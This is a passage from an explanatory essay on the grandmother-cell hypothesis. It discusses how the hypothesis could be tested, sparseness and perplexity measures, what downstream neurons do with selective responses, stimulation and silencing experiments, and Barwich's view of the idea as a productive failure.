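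An experimenter could prevent this by asking the patient to list familiar classes before the recording. Among 10,000 things there are about 50 million possible pairs. If the patient's list contained 5,000 of these pairs, a cell that responded to two random things would match a listed pair about once in 10,000 times. Many matches would therefore be strong evidence for cells that represent classes, and many failures would be evidence against such cells.

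The list would have to be specific to be useful. For the neuron that responded to Aniston and Kudrow but not to their co-stars, Bowers would need evidence that the patient put the two women in a separate category. Otherwise, he would have to argue that the weaker of the two responses fell below the threshold for recognition.

That threshold also needs to be set in advance, since a strict enough one makes graded responses look exclusive. A good test of the threshold would use pictures that the patient recognises on some showings but not on others. If the threshold has anything to do with recognition, the cell's firing should exceed it when the patient names Aniston and stay below it when the patient fails to.

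A third way to protect the hypothesis is to say that the grandmother cells are in another part of the brain. Page calls this reply to the monkey face recordings valid but "somewhat unsatisfactory", because someone could always make it. Bowers claims only that some neurons are grandmother cells, so failing to find one in a small sample can't refute him.

Complete testing would help most with this last problem. If researchers agreed on the classes, the threshold and the brain region, a full record of every neuron there would show whether any met the criteria. The hypothesis is therefore falsifiable in principle, but only after its supporters commit to details that its usual wording leaves open.

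Bowers and colleagues propose a more practical test. Researchers would compare the selectivity of grandmother cells in existing models of face and object recognition with that of neurons recorded while a subject views things it can identify. A model might predict, for example, that a cell responds at least twice as strongly to its own item as to any other. If neurons in the relevant region rarely showed such a gap, that would be evidence against that model, though not necessarily against other grandmother-cell models.

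### A number instead of a label

*Measuring sparseness in the brain* (Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, 2010), the other comment on Bowers, argues that the labels are hard to apply to real data. It places distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes on a continuum, and suggests measuring how sparse a code is instead of labelling it. The type of code may also vary across the brain, with distributed codes in the primary sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas.

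For the imaginary neuron, the graded measure *a* is about 0.05%, the same as for a neuron that responds equally to five of the 10,000 things. A neuron that responds to only one thing would score 0.01%. The measure has the advantage that the critics and Bowers could agree on the number without agreeing on what to call the cell.

But a neuron that responds equally to Aniston, a spider, a bridge, a teapot and a cathedral would also score 0.05%. To separate such cases, Plaut and McClelland propose a second measure, perplexity, which is the degree to which the things that drive a neuron are unrelated. This neuron would have high perplexity, while the imaginary neuron would have low perplexity because everything that drives it resembles Aniston.

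These two measures describe the responses better than a label does, but they don't replace the original question. A localist code can be as sparse as a distributed one. Calculating *a* also requires a list of items, so someone still has to decide whether Aniston and her character Rachel count as one item or two. Neither measure shows whether other neurons use the weak response to Kudrow as information.

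### What other neurons do with the response

Brette (2018) argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that statements about what a neuron encodes often depend on experimental details that aren't in its spikes. For example, a neuron in primary visual cortex might fire at the same rate to a faint edge at its preferred angle and to a bold edge at a different angle. An experimenter who keeps the contrast constant can work out the angle from the firing rate. The next neuron in the brain can't recover the angle from that rate alone, because the rate also depends on the contrast.

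The imaginary Aniston cell raises the same problem. One neuron that receives its signals might fire only when they exceed 15 spikes per second, which would make the cell a detector for Aniston. Another might add signals from hundreds of cells, including the 8 spikes per second that Kudrow produces in this one, and the combined input would indicate which actress is present. The same cell would then be a localist signal for the first neuron and part of a distributed code for the second. Testing the cell with more pictures could not show which use matters for recognition. Researchers would have to trace its connections or change its activity to find out.

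Thomas and French argue that this is the question worth asking. Their title calls grandmother cells "much ado about nothing", but they don't think the dispute is meaningless. They accept that such cells probably exist but doubt that they do much. They compare a grandmother cell to a coloured light that shows which dish a food-serving machine is about to serve. The light is always right, but disconnecting it would not change what the machine serves.

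They describe three ways in which grandmother cells might fit into the brain. In all three, the cells could respond to exactly the same pictures.

| Arrangement | Connections | Effect of silencing every grandmother cell |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | The cells don't connect to the neurons that produce behaviour | None |
| Bottleneck | The cells supply most of the input to those neurons | The person can't recognise their grandmother but recognises everyone else |
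| Integrated | The cells and a distributed population both supply input | Little or none |

Thomas and French consider the integrated arrangement the most likely. Their main evidence is a study of monkeys that had learned to distinguish about 200 pictures of trees from about 200 pictures of other things. A computer program used the activity of 219 inferotemporal neurons to work out which kind of picture a monkey had seen, and was right 83% of the time. Removing the data from 57 neurons that responded to only one category had no significant effect on the program's accuracy, but removing the data from 49 that responded to both and preferred one made it much less accurate.

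This is weaker evidence about causes than Thomas and French suggest. They removed the neurons from the program's data, not from the monkey, so the result shows only that the other neurons carried enough information. The monkey's brain might not have used that information. None of the 57 neurons responded to every picture in its preferred category, so none could have identified all trees on its own, which makes them a poor test of what a true tree cell would do.

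They also cite a review of 79 cases of category-specific deficits in patients, none of which involved the loss of just one familiar thing. Against the idea that scattered copies of a grandmother cell would prevent such a loss, they point out that cells with similar preferences tend to lie together in columns in the inferotemporal cortex. Alzheimer's disease, which begins with limited damage, should therefore sometimes destroy one group and spare the rest.

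That is a reasonable expectation for the inferotemporal cortex, if its columns are sorted finely enough to separate individual people. It is much less reasonable for the medial temporal lobe, where neurons recorded on the same wire typically respond to unrelated things. Such a loss would also be easy to overlook, because a patient who could no longer recognise one former colleague might never mention it, and a standard test is unlikely to include that person.

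### Switching cells on and off

A direct test would change the cells' activity and observe what the subject does. Such tests are routine in artificial networks, and they have shown that a unit can be highly selective without being important. In one case, removing a unit that was nearly perfectly selective for the vowel *i* caused no errors.

Experiments in animals show that small groups of neurons, and sometimes a single neuron, can affect behaviour. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky reported in 2006 that passing a weak current through face-selective sites in the inferotemporal cortex made monkeys more likely to judge a noisy image to be a face. This is good evidence that such sites contribute to seeing faces. But the current activated a cluster of neurons, and the monkeys had to distinguish faces from other things, not one face from another.

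In 2008, Houweling and Brecht stimulated individual neurons in the touch cortex of rats that had learned to report electrical stimulation. The rats responded more often when a single neuron fired than when the experimenters did not stimulate. One cell can therefore influence a decision, but detecting that something happened is much simpler than recognising a grandmother.

In a closer parallel, Robinson and colleagues (2020) used light to activate selected place cells in the mouse hippocampus. Place cells are neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location. Activating a few of them made the mice behave more as they would at that location. This shows that the cells' activity affects behaviour, but not that each cell represents one place and nothing else, since a distributed code could produce the same result.

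The corresponding experiment in a patient would be to activate all the Aniston cells and ask who came to mind, then silence them and see whether the patient could still recognise Aniston and Kudrow. Nobody can target those cells selectively. Suppose 10,000 things had equal shares of the cells, giving Aniston 100,000. An electrode beside one of her cells would also have more than a hundred other neurons within range, nearly all of them representing other things. A current strong enough to reach those neurons would activate them too, but would miss almost all of Aniston's cells. Silencing only the recorded neuron would leave 99,999 others that represent her.

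Light-based methods used in animals can select individual cells, but they usually require inserting a gene into the neurons. Epilepsy patients have no clinical reason to undergo this procedure. The risk of seizures and other safety concerns also limit how much electrical current doctors can use.

Location is a further problem. Plaut and McClelland argue that selective cells in the human hippocampus don't bear directly on Bowers's hypothesis, which concerns how people recognise things by sight. If silencing these cells left recognition intact but impaired memories of Aniston, they would have a function, but not the one Bowers proposed. If silencing them had no effect at all, either nothing uses their activity or other cells can do the same job. Researchers would then have to silence those other cells too.

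### What a failed idea can be good for

Barwich thinks neuroscientists can learn more from the grandmother cell idea by treating it as a failure than by continuing to defend it. She objects that it never developed into an account of how a cell comes to represent something, and that holding on to it has drawbacks, but she doesn't claim that anyone has disproved it.

The idea was attractive because it brought together three findings: neurons respond selectively, specialised neurons cluster in particular regions, and visual signals converge through a series of stages. A cell for one's grandmother seemed the natural end of that series. An experimenter might also actually find such a cell, whereas computational theories of the brain at the time seemed abstract and remote from physiology.

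Barwich argues that this picture drew attention away from other questions, including how the brain separates an object from its background, and made recognition look like a process that runs from simple features up to complete objects. She prefers an explanation based on sparse coding and learned associations, in which expectations and experience also shape a neuron's responses.

The contrast she draws is probably too sharp. Grandmother cells were multimodal from the beginning, and a cell that responds to both a woman's face and her voice must depend on a learned link between the two. A localist code could therefore rely on association as much as a sparse distributed code could. Her argument is stronger as a reason to study how cells acquire their responses, whichever code the brain uses. The neuron that began to fire to the Eiffel Tower after a patient saw a relative there is useful evidence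 on how this happens, though nobody knows what else would have made it fire.
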